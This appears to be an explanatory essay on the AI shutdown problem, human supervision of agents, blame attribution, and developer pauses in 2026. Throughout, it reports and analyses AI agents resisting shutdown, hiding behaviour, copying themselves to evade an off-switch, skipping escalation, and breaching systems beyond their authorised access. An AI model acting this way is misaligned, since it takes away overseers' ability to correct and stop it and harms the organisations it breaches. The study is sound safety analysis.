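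*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving an AI system the goal of shutting down. If the system escaped human control, it would switch itself off, which would also warn people that it had become dangerous. Goldstein considers the system's incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down but argues that the problem is not so serious. That argument is easier to accept for a system that can switch itself off than for one that can get shut down only by alarming people.

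Gaps in preferences are a more unusual idea. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may prefer neither, and still prefer neither after the law firm offers another $100 a year. If she had valued the two careers equally, the extra $100 would have made her prefer law. An agent with such gaps could prefer more facts to fewer when comparing runs of the same length, but have no preference between any short run and any long one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining such gaps with uncertainty about people's goals.

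*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents along these lines to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to choose at random between a short game and a long one, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 10, an agent that picks each half the time averages 5.5 coins, when it could get 10 by always picking the long game.

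How much this matters depends on who should decide when the work ends. A taxi company that sets its own shifts doesn't need a taxi that prefers longer ones, but it does need the taxi to recharge before its battery runs out. A taxi with no preference about how long it runs may have no incentive to recharge.

### Whether present systems meet the conditions

Present LLM agents probably don't meet all of Thornley's conditions, because their stated preferences can change with the task or the options on offer. This is only mildly reassuring, since an agent that doesn't meet the conditions may still resist shutdown for some other reason, or from confusion. Developers are also trying to make agents better at long tasks, and Thornley argues that an agent needs patience and many definite preferences to be useful.

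The theorems also concern agents that can interfere with their own shutdown. Thornley contrasts these agents with MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that cannot stop people from turning it off, whatever its goals. Whether an LLM agent can interfere with its shutdown depends on its runtime as well as the model, since the runtime determines which programs and accounts the agent can reach.

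Thorstad thinks the theorems leave out how a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI system that would rather keep working might prefer to stop once someone asks it to. A request is evidence that carrying on could do harm, and a system that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. This fits the shutdown experiments described earlier, in which clearer instructions removed most of the resistance.

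But developers can't assume that the system cares enough about people's wishes. Thornley points out that an agent trained not to block its shutdown button might still hide its behaviour, offer misleading arguments, or build a copy of itself that ignores the button. Training against each of these behaviours wouldn't show that the agent had learned not to interfere with shutdown in general. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience without ignoring urgent warnings of an existential catastrophe, the case that concerns him. He is right that the theorems alone don't establish that danger. An agent may have less reason to take a request seriously when the stakes are lower, though, as when an operator wants to stop a trading agent from losing money.

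Krakovna and Kramár, whose result Thorstad also discusses, assume that training fixes how an agent behaves in the situations it meets but leaves every possible goal for other situations equally likely. In some new situations, most of these goals would then favour avoiding shutdown, because shutting down is only one option among many. Thorstad answers that AI systems generalise from what they have learned, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one.

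This is a good objection to treating all goals as equally likely, but systems may still generalise in ways their developers don't want. The model that learned to write insecure code, for example, generalised by behaving badly in unrelated areas.

### How the supervisor's attention changes the sum

The off-switch game treats the human's error rate as fixed, but in practice it depends on what the system asks of her. Suppose she gets 5% of her decisions wrong when she has a few requests a day, and half of them wrong when she has hundreds. In our first example, waiting for her decision is worth 5.46 on a quiet day and 0.6 on a busy one. Acting without her is worth 1.2, so on a busy day a robot designed only to benefit her would have a reason to act without her.

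The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves operators to watch for rare failures, which people can't do well for long. It also deprives them of the practice they need to take over, even though the cases left to them may be the hardest. An LLM agent that rarely fails could therefore be harder to supervise than one that fails often.

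Developers can change what supervisors must attend to. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, which always stop the work at a fixed step, from escalation, in which the agent decides when to ask for help. A benefits office might place a checkpoint before any official decision goes out, and have the agent escalate an application whose documents contradict each other. Checkpoints make it easy for an auditor to see where a person reviewed the work. Escalation reserves the supervisor's attention for unusual cases, so the agent can work alone most of the time and still get human help.

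But escalation has the same weakness as deference in the off-switch game. An overconfident agent won't ask, and its supervisor may take its silence to mean that all is well. This is a real risk with LLM agents. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that they can misjudge their own abilities. Safin and Balta add that an agent that asks too often or too vaguely loses people's trust.

They also point out that human approval doesn't make an action reversible. Having the agent prepare drafts is therefore useful even when somebody checks its work.

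So supervision can change form as autonomy grows, with supervisors approving fewer actions and inspecting more exceptions, drafts and records. The number of approvals doesn't show whether supervision also gets weaker, because someone who approves everything may have good reason to trust the system or may have stopped reading the requests. An operator could test this, and estimate *e* directly, by mixing a few deliberately bad requests in with the real ones, in a setting where approving them would do no harm, and counting how many the supervisor catches.

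### Whom people see as the cause

When supervision fails, people have to decide who caused the damage. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American volunteers to judge a fictional case in which an AI system makes money by hacking bank accounts. They varied how much the system decided for itself, and a little over 50 people read each version. The volunteers rated the system and its user separately, each from 0 to 100.

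| Who chose the goal and the means | System as cause | User as cause | Blame for system | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose both | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money, and the system chose hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The system chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The judgements shifted sharply from the user to the system when the system chose the means. They barely changed further when it also chose the goal, although this was a large increase in autonomy. People seem to care more about who decided to commit the crime than about who wanted the money.

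The experiment can't fully separate autonomy from guilt, because the user who chose the means also ordered a crime, while the other users did nothing obviously wrong. A version in which the user specified a lawful method that went badly would help show how much of the shift came from autonomy.

People also judged humans and machines differently for doing the same thing. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI system told a human to hack the accounts and he obeyed, volunteers rated the human as the main cause. People apparently excuse machines, but not humans, for following orders, perhaps because they assume that a human could have refused.

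Adding the developer to the story lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the system. Volunteers held the developer strongly responsible, whether it had ignored worrying results from safety tests or never run the tests. This somewhat weakens Timaite and Castelle's concern that calling a product an agent lets its maker escape blame, at least when people hear what the maker did.

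Describing the system in more detail also changed how volunteers judged causes. In another version, a language model planned the hacking and a separate "agentic tool" carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, and volunteers saw the tool as more of a cause than the model. A company's description of its product's architecture could influence how people judge its customers.

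None of this shows who was in control or who ought to pay. The volunteers read short stories that made clear what each party had done, whereas establishing that after a real accident may take months. But courts often rely on common sense about causes, so these intuitions may affect how they treat operators whose agents do harm.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, developers stopped some of their own work after agents went beyond what they were authorised to do. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity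 evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that exceeded its permitted network access during a training run on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

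Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

These cases show that developers can still stop training and withhold a model, even at considerable commercial cost. They don't show whether the agents would resist being shut down, because a developer can usually end a training run on its own computers without the agent's cooperation. In this respect, the agent is more like MuZero than like the robot in the off-switch game. The cases also don't show how often agents exceed their authority, because we would need to know in how many runs the agents stayed within their limits.

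The power to stop an AI system helps little until somebody notices a reason to use it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July.
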